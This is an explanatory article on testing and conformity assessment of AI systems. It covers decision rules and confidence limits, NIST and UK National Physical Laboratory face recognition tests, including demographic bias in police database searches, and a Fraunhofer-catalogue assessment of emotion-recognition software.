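# Testing and evaluating AI systems: standards, practice and the institutes that do it

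## What evaluating an AI system for conformity involves

Conformity assessment means showing whether something meets stated requirements. The object may be a kettle, a blood-testing laboratory, a welder's skill or a piece of software, and the requirements may come from a law, a technical standard or a contract. The practice developed around manufactured goods, but regulators and engineers now apply it to AI systems that compare faces, rank job applicants, read medical scans or answer questions in ordinary language. Developers have to show that such a system is fit for its use, outside laboratories and certifiers check their evidence, and public authorities act on the result.

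ISO and IEC, which set international technical standards, maintain a common vocabulary for this work. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines a requirement as any stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general. An assessment counts as a conformity assessment whether it ends in a pass or a failure.

An imaginary case helps distinguish the terms. A public office buys software that marks each incoming letter as urgent or routine, so clerks can open the urgent ones first.

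| Term | Meaning | In the office's case |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determining a characteristic of the object by following a procedure | Running a batch of letters through the software and counting the wrong marks |
| Inspection | Examining the object and judging whether it conforms, if need be by professional judgement | An expert tries the screens and judges whether clerks can overrule a mark |
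| Audit | Gathering information and weighing it objectively against requirements already on paper | Checking whether the developer records every retraining |
| Verification | Confirming that a claim about past events or results is true | Checking the developer's figures from last year's trial |
| Validation | Confirming that a claim about an intended use is plausible | Checking the claim that the software will suit this office's mail |
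| Declaration | The provider's own statement that the object meets the requirements | The developer signs |
| Certification | A third party's statement to the same effect | An independent body signs |
| Accreditation | A third party's statement that an assessing body is competent, impartial and consistent | Someone vouches for the independent body |

People who work on AI do not always keep to these meanings. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a framework for testers across the UK government, uses "testing" for checks on the whole system, including its interfaces and data flows. It uses "evaluation" for interpreting the evidence from testing to judge the performance of the model, the trained component that turns an input into an output. "Verification" is a check that the system matches its specification, and "validation" is a check that it suits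 real conditions of use. In the AI industry at large, "evaluation" commonly means any organised measurement of a model, whether or not anyone has stated a requirement. Without a stated requirement, even an excellent measurement cannot establish conformity.

### Who checks whom

ISO/IEC call an assessment activity first-party when the provider of the object performs it, and second-party when someone with a user's interest in the object does. In a third-party activity, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object. Because the category depends on control, a consultant from an outside firm who audits the letter-sorting software on the developer's behalf and under the developer's control is doing first-party work. The examples of second parties include regulators who enforce consumer protection law, on the reasoning that they represent users.

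Someone also has to check the assessors. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from two European standards organisations, divides conformity assessment into five levels. Level 5 is the object being assessed and the requirements on it. Level 4 contains the rules for assessing particular products or sectors, and level 3 contains the general rules for assessment. Level 2 covers the competence that a laboratory or certifier must prove to an accreditation body. Level 1 covers the requirements on accreditation bodies themselves, which recognise one another's work through international agreements.

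The developer is responsible for the system, an assessor checks the developer, and an accreditation body checks the assessor. The state may authorize the accreditation body and may designate particular assessors (EU law calls these notified bodies), and its market-surveillance offices enforce the law on products already in use. Accreditation shows that a laboratory can carry out a given method competently, but it doesn't show that the method is good. This limit matters a good deal for AI.

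### Processes and products

An assessor can examine the system or the organisation that makes it. For the office's software, a process assessment would cover how the developer collects letters for training, who approves a new version and what happens to complaints. A product assessment would run the software on a set of letters and report an error rate, which a certificate for the developer's management does not include. That error rate would apply only to the version and letters tested, and would give no assurance about the software after next month's retraining.

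The case for examining processes predates the current wave of AI. According to CEN-CENELEC, notified bodies under the EU's former medical device rules expected software makers to submit their full quality system for assessment. Nobody can test software exhaustively, so checks on the finished product gave too little assurance of safety. The current rules dropped that obligation, but CEN-CENELEC know of no software device maker that has chosen the routes that examine a representative design and then check production.

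That is a good reason to add process evidence but a weaker reason to do without measurement, because a developer can follow every step of a documented procedure and still produce software that misses a tenth of the urgent letters.

### From a requirement to a decision

Suppose the office's contract requires the software to be "accurate". The word is known to be ambiguous even for ordinary instruments. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), from the United Kingdom's accreditation body, UKAS, gives the example of a scale that must weigh loads "with an accuracy of 0.1 kg". This could mean a limit on the error, the resolution of the display or the uncertainty of the measurement.

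The overall error rate can be misleading for software that sorts an office's letters into urgent and routine. If two letters in a hundred are urgent, software that marks every letter routine is wrong only 2% of the time but misses every urgent one. The office would do better to measure the share of urgent letters that the software misses. It should also set a separate limit on false alarms, because software that marks every letter urgent misses none of the urgent ones. *Estimating Instrument Performance* (Lu, 2020) describes the same trade-off for instruments that detect radioactive material.

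The next step is to write the test method, a procedure precise enough for someone else to repeat. It has to specify how testers sample the letters, who decides which letters are actually urgent, which version of the software testers run and how many times they run it on each letter.

Then someone has to set the acceptance threshold, the value that the measured property must meet. General AI standards can offer little help here. Bisconti and Galisai argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) that no single threshold makes sense across sectors, since a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define the families of tests and that each sector set its own thresholds. Suppose the office chooses a maximum miss rate of 5%, so the software may miss at most one urgent letter in twenty.

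The test then produces a number with some uncertainty. A decision rule is the agreed procedure for turning that number into a verdict, including how to account for the uncertainty. UKAS observe that many published test standards contain no decision rule, and that many omit uncertainty altogether. Some customers ask laboratories to ignore it. An accredited laboratory may not report a verdict that ignores uncertainty, because the risk of the verdict being wrong would be unknown, and UKAS call such a decision "worthless". The laboratory may instead report the measurement alone and leave the customer to judge.

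A small margin can greatly reduce the risk of accepting something that does not conform, as one of UKAS's examples shows. A customer wants to know whether a thread holds a load of 10 newtons. The laboratory can measure the load to within 0.1 newtons, so it applies 10.1 newtons. If the thread holds, the chance that the true load was below 10 newtons is about 2.3%. The extra 0.1 newtons is a guard band, a margin between the limit in the requirement and the limit the tester applies. Without a guard band, a measured value exactly on the limit leaves a 50% risk of wrong acceptance.

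### Six errors in 200, thirty in 1,000

Error rates need a margin too, and its size depends mostly on the number of trials. Suppose the testers run 200 urgent letters through the software and it misses six. The observed miss rate is 3%, well below 5%. But software with a true miss rate of exactly 5% would, by chance, miss six or fewer of 200 letters about 12% of the time.

The usual remedy is a one-sided upper confidence limit. The tester supposes a higher and higher true rate *p*, until a result as good as the observed one would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For six errors in 200 trials, the limit is the value of *p* that solves

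Σ C(200, *i*) · *pⁱ* · (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over *i* = 0 to 6,

where C(200, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* letters out of 200. Faust (1990), in *Tables of Confidence Limits for Proportions*, gives an equivalent equation and some hundreds of pages of solutions, for US Air Force testers who had no suitable computer program. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out the same exact method for use with software.

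The upper limit is about 5.8%, which is above the maximum the office allows, so the test has not shown conformity. With 30 misses in 1,000 letters, the observed rate is still 3%, but the upper limit falls to about 4% and the software passes.

| | 200 letters | 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Misses observed | 6 (3%) | 30 (3%) |
| One-sided 95% upper limit | about 5.8% | about 4% |
| Conformity with the 5% limit | not shown | shown |
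| Most misses that would still pass | 4 (2%) | 38 (3.8%) |
| Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 3% | about 28% | about 94% |

The fourth row is a form of guard band. The software's measured rate must be three percentage points below the limit with 200 letters, but only 1.2 points below it with 1,000. The last row shows that a small test disadvantages the developer, because good software fails it more often than not. The public is equally protected in both columns, since software whose true rate is 5% or worse has at most a one-in-twenty chance of passing. Lu describes the central problem of performance testing as this balance between accepting products that meet the target and rejecting inferior ones often enough. Running more trials improves both.

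Failing to show that a system conforms is different from showing that it doesn't. Software with a true miss rate of 2% could easily miss six letters in 200, or 3%. A decision rule can allow for this by including a third verdict, "undetermined". In an example from UKAS, a tester accepts an electronic component if the probability that it conforms is at least 95%, rejects it at 90% or below, and sets it aside as undetermined in between. The component in the example is set aside because its probability is 92%.

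All of this must be written down before the test, because someone who has already seen the six misses can choose the verdict by choosing the rule. Changing the formula alone can change the result. The simplest textbook method, the Wald interval, adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate and gives an upper limit of 4.98%, which is a pass. The Wilson method, which NIST recommends for almost all sample sizes, gives 5.7%, which is a fail. Lu warns against relying on the Wald interval even when samples are fairly large, but a developer who needs a pass could cite many textbooks that support it. Lowering the confidence level from 95% to 80%, a level Lu mentions as an option, reduces the exact limit to about 4.5%, which is also a pass.

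Repeating the test also raises the chance of passing. Software with a true miss rate of exactly 5% has less than a 3% chance of passing any one test of 200 letters, but its chance of passing at least one of ten tests with fresh letters is nearly one in four. A sound rule therefore also fixes the number of trials, what counts as an error and how many attempts the developer gets.

Faust states that the formula requires independent observations, each with the same chance of an error. Forty letters from one law firm, or five runs on the same letter, provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials.

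### Where AI strains the chain

Measurement scientists judge a test's consistency under two sets of conditions. Repeatability is the agreement between results when the procedure, operators, equipment and place stay the same and little time passes, according to *Repeatability/Reproducibility*, a page from the French engineering school AgroParisTech. Reproducibility is the agreement between results when the place and operators change.

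Many AI systems have trouble even with repeatability. The same model, with the same input and nominally the same settings, can produce different outputs from one run to the next. Engineers can suppress the variation by fixing the random seeds, hardware and software versions, but Bisconti and Galisai point out that the resulting system often no longer resembles the one in service. They propose requiring stable measured properties instead of identical outputs. A laboratory would take a baseline with everything fixed, vary the conditions in a controlled way, and report how much the results change across runs and machines. Under that definition, a given letter may be classified as urgent in one run and routine in another, as long as the miss rate holds steady. This seems the right definition for judging the product, though it offers little to the person whose letter is classified differently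 between runs.

Data cause a separate difficulty. A model's behavior depends on its training examples, which other people have often collected and documented badly, and Bisconti and Galisai note that a small shift in the mix of inputs can greatly reduce performance. The 4% limit from the longer test holds for letters like the ones tested, but not if the office starts to receive handwritten letters.

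People also often disagree about the right answer. Two experienced clerks may differ on whether a letter is urgent, and the miss rate depends on whose opinion the testers adopt. UKAS describes a similar problem in an older field, textile testing, where an inspector grades fading on a scale from "none" to "total". Nobody can state an uncertainty for "moderate", but the laboratory can report that the inspector misclassifies fewer than 0.5% of reference samples. This requires reference samples with an agreed grade, and there may be none for urgency, offensiveness or the quality of an essay. A few wrong labels can change the verdict. If the clerks mislabel 2% of the 200 letters, four labels are wrong in a test that allows only four misses.

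A test can be repeatable and reproducible and still lack validity, meaning that it does not measure the property it is named for. Suppose the clerks who labelled the test letters mostly looked for the word "urgent", and the software learned to do the same. Every laboratory would find the same low miss rate, but the software would still overlook the tenant who calmly describes a gas smell. Bisconti and Galisai complain more generally that benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for AI models, often reward surface pattern matching. More trials or a stricter decision rule will not correct this, because the confidence limit applies only to what the test actually measures.

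Finally, an AI system can change after it has been assessed. Developers retrain and update their models, sometimes every few weeks, and the mail the systems handle changes too. Boban asks government teams to retest whenever the data, the model or the surrounding software changes. ISO/IEC use the term "surveillance" for the general practice of systematically repeating an assessment so that an earlier statement of conformity stays valid. If it does not, the statement is suspended or withdrawn. But a full evaluation after every update can cost more than anyone will pay. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want standards to distinguish what a developer can monitor continuously, what needs a periodic test, and which changes are large enough to require a formal reassessment.

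## Face recognition tests by national measurement institutes

NIST comes close to fully evaluating face recognition software after every update by keeping one test open all year. Developers may submit a new version every four calendar months, and NIST measures it in the same way as the last one. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported a pause in the testing in 2025.

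### From shared tasks to a standing test

NIST developed its approach by testing speech and text systems. In the late 1980s it began comparing speech-recognition systems for the US defence research agency DARPA, and in 1992 it started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) for search software. In shared tasks like these, the organiser gives every participant the same inputs, withholds the correct answers and scores the results with one agreed metric. At TREC, research groups searched the same documents for the same topics and submitted ranked results, and NIST's assessors judged which documents were relevant. When groups score themselves on their own collections, the results don't show which method is better. NIST still organises challenges for developers, and those planned for 2026 include AI-generated text and image watermarks.

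When participants in a shared task run the software on their own computers, they see the test inputs and could correct the output by hand or tune next year's system to this year's data. In NIST's face recognition tests, developers send their software to the institute instead, and the images never leave it. Because the images are kept from developers, NIST can reuse them for years and compare new and old algorithms on the same photographs.

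NIST's main set of photographs in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) contained 26.6 million images of 12.3 million people. A standing test lets the institute answer new questions quickly. When people began wearing masks in 2020, NIST measured the effect on accuracy. By that November it had results for 152 algorithms (NIST, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*), 65 of which developers had submitted since mid-March.

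### How a test runs

The simplest task is one-to-one verification, as when a border gate compares a traveller's face with a passport photograph. The developer adapts the algorithm to NIST's programming interface and submits it. NIST's staff then run it on many pairs of photographs, and the software returns a similarity score for each pair.

The software declares a match if the score reaches a set value, the match threshold. NIST knows which pairs show the same person, so it can count two kinds of error. In a false match, photographs of two different people score at or above the threshold. In a false non-match, two photographs of one person score below it. The match threshold is a setting of the software, not an acceptance threshold for the product.

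Suppose a tiny test has five same-person pairs, with scores of 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 and 0.72, and five different-person pairs, with scores of 0.83, 0.76, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.30.

| Match threshold | False non-matches | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.80 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.70 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Lowering the threshold reduces false non-matches but increases false matches. No threshold eliminates both, because the software gives one pair of strangers a score of 0.83, higher than it gives two of the genuine pairs. Eliminating both errors would require a better algorithm.

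Each algorithm has its own scoring scale, so a score of 0.8 from one developer's product doesn't mean the same as 0.8 from another's. To compare algorithms, NIST fixes the false match rate, for instance at one in a million, finds the threshold at which each algorithm has that rate, and reports the false non-match rate at that threshold.

Showing with 95% confidence that the false match rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent comparisons, even if none of them produces a false match. Photographs of 10,000 people yield almost 50 million pairs of different people, although pairs that share a person are not fully independent.

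Police usually need one-to-many identification, in which the software compares one photograph, the probe, with a database and returns a list of candidates. The more photographs it searches, the more likely it is to return a wrong person. If the false match rate is one in a million and the comparisons are independent, a search of 180,000 photographs would return at least one wrong person about 16% of the time, and a search of 19 million would return 19 wrong people on average. A threshold that works well at a border gate can therefore be useless for searching a national database.

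### Rankings now, and a finding from 2019

Hundreds of algorithms now appear in NIST's one-to-one rankings. In the January 2026 update, an algorithm from the company Entrust rose from 289th to 178th at matching visa photographs with border photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*. The same algorithm ranked 131st at matching border photographs with pictures from kiosks, so a rank means little unless the reader knows which types of image were compared. The leaders had barely changed by the March update, apart from a strong new entry from the developer ROC, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. In August, the French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced "top performance" in the one-to-many test.

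NIST's best-known result on demographic groups dates from December 2019, when it published measurements of demographic differences for nearly 200 algorithms, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations*. ID Tech Wire puts the number at 189, from 99 vendors, and reports that African American women were more likely than other groups to receive a false positive in one-to-many searches. Algorithms have improved a great deal since then, but organisations don't always install the improved versions. British police, for example, were still using software with the same weakness in 2025.

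### The National Physical Laboratory's tests

The National Physical Laboratory, the United Kingdom's measurement institute, tests individual systems for the ways police use them. It did its 2023 study for London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, which wanted to know how their algorithm, made by the Japanese company NEC, performed in operation. The two forces already knew from NIST's work that the algorithm was among the good ones, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023).

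In live recognition, where cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, differences in false matches between groups depended on the threshold. Computer Weekly reported that a setting of 0.6 gave about one false match per 6,000 people with a watchlist of 10,000 images, and no statistically significant difference between groups. At 0.58 and 0.56, false matches increased and a significant imbalance appeared, with more Black people among those affected, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

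A later test, with larger consequences, covered the software that police forces across the UK use to search the Police National Database for the faces of unknown suspects. The suspects' images usually come from security cameras, phones or social media. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, commissioned the laboratory to test version 5.5 of the software, which is made by the company Cognitec. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts the database at about 19 million photographs of people in custody and the number of searches at around 25,000 a month.

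The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test that used pictures of 401 volunteers, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Each volunteer posed for custody-style portraits, smartphone pictures and ordinary camera shots, and nearly all took selfies. To make the database realistic, the testers added about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 for each combination of two genders and three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and white).

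The testers then ran two sets of searches. In 3,513 searches, the volunteer's portrait was in the database, and the software should have found it. In the other 3,914, it was not, and the software should have returned nobody. Without a threshold, the software ranked the correct person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but it also returned candidates for every person who was not in the database. The next table gives the results with a threshold.

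| Match threshold | Correct person returned | Wrong person returned, all groups | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

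The second column covers searches for people who were in the database, and the columns to its right cover searches for people who were not. Moving from 0.85 to 0.80 finds another 1.6% of the people who are there, but produces more than ten times as many wrong results. At 0.80, the software returned a wrong person in about one in ten searches for Black women, compared with one in a thousand for white women. The rates for Asian women (3.0%) and Asian men (5.3%) were also much higher than those for white people.

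These percentages are based on few people. The 9.9% comes from searches using about ten pictures of each of 60 Black women, and searches for the same woman are not independent. The laboratory gives a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, about twice what the same number of independent searches would produce. Even so, the plausible range of roughly 5% to 15% is far above the rate for white women.

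Results also differ between groups at a high threshold. At 0.90 the software produced no false positives, but it found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones. It found 83% of the Black men. A missed match mostly affects the investigation, which loses a lead, while a false positive can make a suspect of someone whose picture happens to be in the database.

The demographic mix of false candidates also depends on whom police search for. The laboratory recalculated the false candidates as if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. By its arrest counts, Black women made up about 1% of the people arrested in the six groups, but they would make up 9% of the top-ranked false candidates at a threshold of 0.70. White men made up 69% of arrests and would make up 29% of those candidates. The 9% and 29% figures assume the test's balanced database,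 and a real custody database probably contains far more white men.

Under the laboratory's definition, a system may count as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. A small test is more likely to find no significant difference, even though it makes it harder to prove that an error rate is below a limit. At 0.85 the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for white women, and the laboratory considered this gap too small to assess as significant with these volunteers. A study with ten times as many people might have reached a different conclusion about the same software. The laboratory recognises that a smaller group would have weakened the test, but a limit on the size of the difference would be a safer criterion than significance alone.

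Real searches are also harder than the ones in the test. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while police often search with a frame from a security camera. The national database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike.

### What police did with the threshold

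Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used internal documents to reconstruct what happened next. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the next month.

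That fall is hard to interpret. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from the lowest in the table to the highest lost only about 8% of the correct matches, whereas the number of police searches that returned a candidate fell by three-quarters. Either most of the lost candidates were the wrong people, or real police images score much lower than the volunteers' photographs did. The forces' complaint would be serious only in the second case. The council's figures can't distinguish the two, because they count searches that returned anyone, not just those that returned the right person.

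The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. However, the Home Office's summary gives the chance of finding a person who is in the database as over 99% at the operational threshold. If that figure comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold is about 0.80 or lower, in the range where false positives differ most visibly between groups. In the same summary, the Home Office says the problem arises "in a limited set of circumstances".

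The government's main defence is that people check every result. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both review a potential match and treat it as intelligence to follow up, never as evidence. The council's documents recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. But Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the police inspectorate found investigators who did not know the rule. In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on a result and taken inappropriate action. Inspectors also found users uploading blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. The laboratory expressly excluded human checking from its evaluation, so its error rates do not show whether officers catch the mistakes.

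Police were also running old software. Cognitec was already selling version 5.9 when the laboratory's results on version 5.5 came out. The company told the trade publication Biometric Update that its upgrades had significantly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The laboratory's figures are for version 5.5, so they cannot confirm this claim.

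### NIST's tests beyond faces

In July 2026 NIST began to apply its experience with hidden data to other kinds of AI through a voluntary programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to the road map from NIST (2026), data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it, model providers submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores. The programme is separate from the US government's security testing of the most capable models.

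Keeping test data secret matters even more for general-purpose models than for face recognition. Developers train these models on enormous quantities of text and images from the internet, which may include the questions and answers of a published test. A model can then score well by recalling the answers. NIST protects the datasets and the submitted models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not classified.

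The first three tasks are for models that take both images and text, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* explains how each works. In the quantum task, the model sees part of a diagram of electrical measurements from a quantum dot, a tiny semiconductor structure that can hold single electrons. It must give the probabilities that the picture shows two dots, one dot or none. The score is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the model's probabilities and an expert's label. A model that is certain and wrong receives three times the penalty of one that spreads its probability evenly over the three answers, so the metric discourages overconfidence.

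In the genomics task, the model receives an image of a small region of a genome with a list of variants, which are places where the genome differs from a reference genome. It must decide whether software identified all of them correctly. NIST averages the rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, giving them equal weight. In the public safety task, the model receives three frames from a video and must decide whether they show evidence of an emergency or similar event. The score is a weighted sum of misses and false alarms. The weights determine how many false alarms count as much as one missed event, and different weights could change the ranking.

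The tests range from 641 trials for quantum dots to 3,000 for public safety and 10,000 for genomics, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*. NIST reports a 95% confidence interval beside each score, so readers can see how much less precise the smaller tests are. Because the data is hidden, outsiders cannot check the experts' labels for mistakes.

The programme is young. It opened with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST accepts very few additions in the first of four planned phases. NIST eventually aims to include hundreds of tasks. For now, its *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data or new tasks. A hospital, for example, could not infer from a model's good genomics score that it would read the hospital's own scans well.

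### Measurement without a pass mark

NIST does not endorse products, and neither institute sets an acceptance threshold for the systems it measures. A user can therefore commission an excellent test, learn that the software often returns false matches for Black women, and keep using it. British police did roughly this for over a year. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC), which represents elected police commissioners, concluded that forces had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

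How many false suspects are acceptable for each true one depends on whether police are looking for a murderer or a shoplifter, and on how carefully officers check the results. Metrologists have no special knowledge of what is acceptable and no mandate to decide it, so the laboratory shouldn't be expected to set the limit. Metrologists can show the trade-off at each setting, as the laboratory's table does.

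Published or commissioned measurements sometimes change what users do. The Metropolitan Police had paused its live face recognition and said that the laboratory's 2023 findings gave it the confidence to resume. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, reports that Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. In March 2026 the laboratory tested another live system, Corsight's Apollo 4, at three thresholds. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that differences between groups were not significant at the upper two, 55 and 63 on that product's scale, so a force that wants to act on the result can use one of those settings.

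The failure over the national database was that the police chose their own threshold, then relaxed it after seeing how many leads they lost under the stricter one. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, told Parliament in March 2026 that the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds. *Police* (Jones, 2026) explains that one chief constable sets the value for all forces, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches. The data protection regulator could not object at the time because it heard of the bias only in late November 2025, according to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The reversal would have been much harder if, before the test, someone other than the police had published a limit on false positives for every group.

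The ministry has since bought a replacement algorithm from IDEMIA, which the laboratory has also tested. Jones told Parliament that it "can be used at settings with no statistically significant bias". Cognitec's software also had such settings, but police stopped using one of them within a month.

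## An emotion-recognition system assessed with the Fraunhofer catalogue

The Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, a German guide to checking AI products, requires assessors to choose an acceptance threshold and justify it in writing, whereas NIST and the National Physical Laboratory leave the threshold to others. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) used the catalogue to assess software that reads emotions from faces. The software failed the first assessment, then passed a second after they repaired the faults they had found.

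The software is part of RIOT, an interactive art installation by Karen Palmer. A visitor stands in front of a film while a webcam records their face, and the story changes with the emotion the software detects. The original software, an open-source tool called EmoPy, no longer had active developers, so in earlier papers the researchers could list its faults but not correct them. For the new study, they rebuilt it as closely as they could from its published documentation and named the result EmoTorch.

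They call the exercise "self-certification". In ISO/IEC's terms it is a first-party assessment, because certification requires a third party.

### How the catalogue works

Fraunhofer IAIS, near Bonn, published the catalogue in German in July 2021 and in English in January 2023. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia supported the work. The institute intends the catalogue for developers who want to build a trustworthy system and auditors who want to examine one (Fraunhofer IAIS, *AI Assessment Catalog*). Its 160 pages are organised around six dimensions: reliability, fairness, transparency, data protection, safety and security, and the balance of control between people and software (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*).

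The assessor first describes what the system does, where people will use it and how its parts fit together. In the protection-requirement analysis, the assessor then rates each dimension low, medium or high according to the damage a malfunction could cause. For fairness, software that helps decide on visas is rated high, software that guesses a person's age from a photograph medium, and software that predicts machine failures low. The assessor can skip any dimension rated low. Reliability can never be rated low, because a random number generator could replace any system whose wrong outputs did no harm.

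Each remaining dimension has several risk areas. For reliability, they are ordinary inputs, disturbed inputs, inputs the system was never meant to handle, estimates of uncertainty, and changes during operation. In each area, the assessor analyses the risks, sets objectives and turns them into criteria, preferably a metric with a target range. Poretschkin and colleagues list many metrics, including those that follow from 19 definitions of fairness, but prescribe no target values because these depend on the application. They illustrate this with the BLEU score, which rates a machine translation from 0 to 100 by its similarity to a human one. A German standardisation roadmap recommends a score of at least 35 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters.

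The developer then supplies evidence that the system meets the criteria. This evidence is a document, a test report or a description of a process, depending on the measure, and it may concern the data, the trained model, the software around it or its operation. The assessor uses the evidence to build an argument, first for each risk area, then for each dimension and finally for the whole system.

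In the final verdict, a system with an unacceptable remaining risk in any dimension rated medium or high cannot count as trustworthy. If a remaining risk is acceptable but not negligible, the system can pass only if the assessor shows that the risk is practically unavoidable because of a conflict between dimensions. For example, publishing more about how a model works makes it more transparent but also helps attackers.

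### Right half the time, at 27% confidence

Autischer and colleagues rated reliability and fairness as medium for the installation and assessed only these two. The baseline model was a small neural network with about 1,700 parameters that sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise. It was right for 53.88% of the validation pictures, which the researchers had kept out of training, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

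For each face, a model of this kind assigns the four emotions probabilities that add up to 100% and selects the most probable one. The probability of that emotion is the model's confidence. With four emotions, confidence cannot fall below 25%, and the baseline's average was about 27%. A typical output would be 27% for anger, 25% for fear and 24% each for calm and surprise.

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads the probability:

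H = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*, summed over the four emotions,

where *pᵢ* is the share of emotion *i* and ln is the natural logarithm. A model that puts everything on one emotion has an entropy of 0. A perfectly even split gives ln 4, or about 1.386, and the typical output above gives 1.385. The baseline's entropy of 1.38 therefore means that its outputs were almost uniform.

Accuracy does not reflect this, because it depends only on which emotion has the largest share, not on whether that emotion leads by two points or by ninety. Confidence matters when someone acts on it. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of a production line where the software's uncertainty determines which products a person inspects again. The baseline's flat outputs would make it hard to tell a clear case from a doubtful one.

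Autischer and colleagues conclude that the baseline was not dependable, but the result may have another explanation. They trained it with a cosine loss, which measures whether the model's four raw outputs point towards the right answer, regardless of their size. Raw outputs of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 point exactly at the first emotion, yet softmax, the usual formula for turning raw outputs into probabilities, gives that emotion about 27% and each of the others 24%. If the researchers calculated confidence this way, the 27% may partly reflect the scale of the outputs. Multiplying all the raw outputs by a constant greater than 1 would then raise the confidence without changing any prediction. This is a form of temperature scaling, one of the corrections in the catalogue.

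The second fault was in the data. None of the pictures were labelled by sex, race or age, so nobody could check whether the software worked equally well for different groups. When the researchers added estimated labels, they found that the pictures were mostly of white people and that the middle age groups dominated.

### The repairs and the second assessment

The researchers added a third collection of pictures, which brought the total to 23,630. They made 259,930 training and evaluation samples by altering these pictures to imitate poor lighting, blur, head coverings and strands of hair. They halved the number of calm faces, which had been too common, and gave rare emotions more weight in training. The new network has more than 300,000 parameters. The researchers also replaced the cosine loss with cross-entropy, which directly rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the right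 answer.

| | Baseline | Enhanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Average confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (maximum 1.386) | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | about −27 points | about +10.5 points |
| Accuracy by sex, race and age | not measured | measured |

The enhanced model met the minimum accuracy of 60%. It was right for 69.78% of female faces and 66.22% of male ones, a gap of 3.56 points. By race, accuracy was nearly 70% for white people, 67% for Asian people and 62% for African-American people, and the largest gap was 7.85 points. Accuracy exceeded 68% in every age group under 70, but was only 45.61% for people aged 70 and over. Among the altered pictures, accuracy was low only for the blurred ones, at 54.89%.

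Autischer and colleagues concluded that the system satisfied the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness.

### How much the pass is worth

Sampling error does not put the overall result in doubt. With an observed accuracy of 68.19%, about 200 independent pictures would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the true accuracy is above 60%. The 60% target is harder to defend, because the catalogue requires a detailed justification for every target and the paper gives none for this one. It may well be adequate for an art installation, where a misread face makes the film follow a different branch.

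Whether a model reaches 60% also depends on the pictures. The baseline scored 51.29% on one of its two collections and 60.80% on the other, so it would have passed on the second collection alone. The enhanced model was tested on a new mixture that includes the third collection, so some of the 14-point improvement may come from easier pictures. The researchers could have checked this by running the baseline on the new test set.

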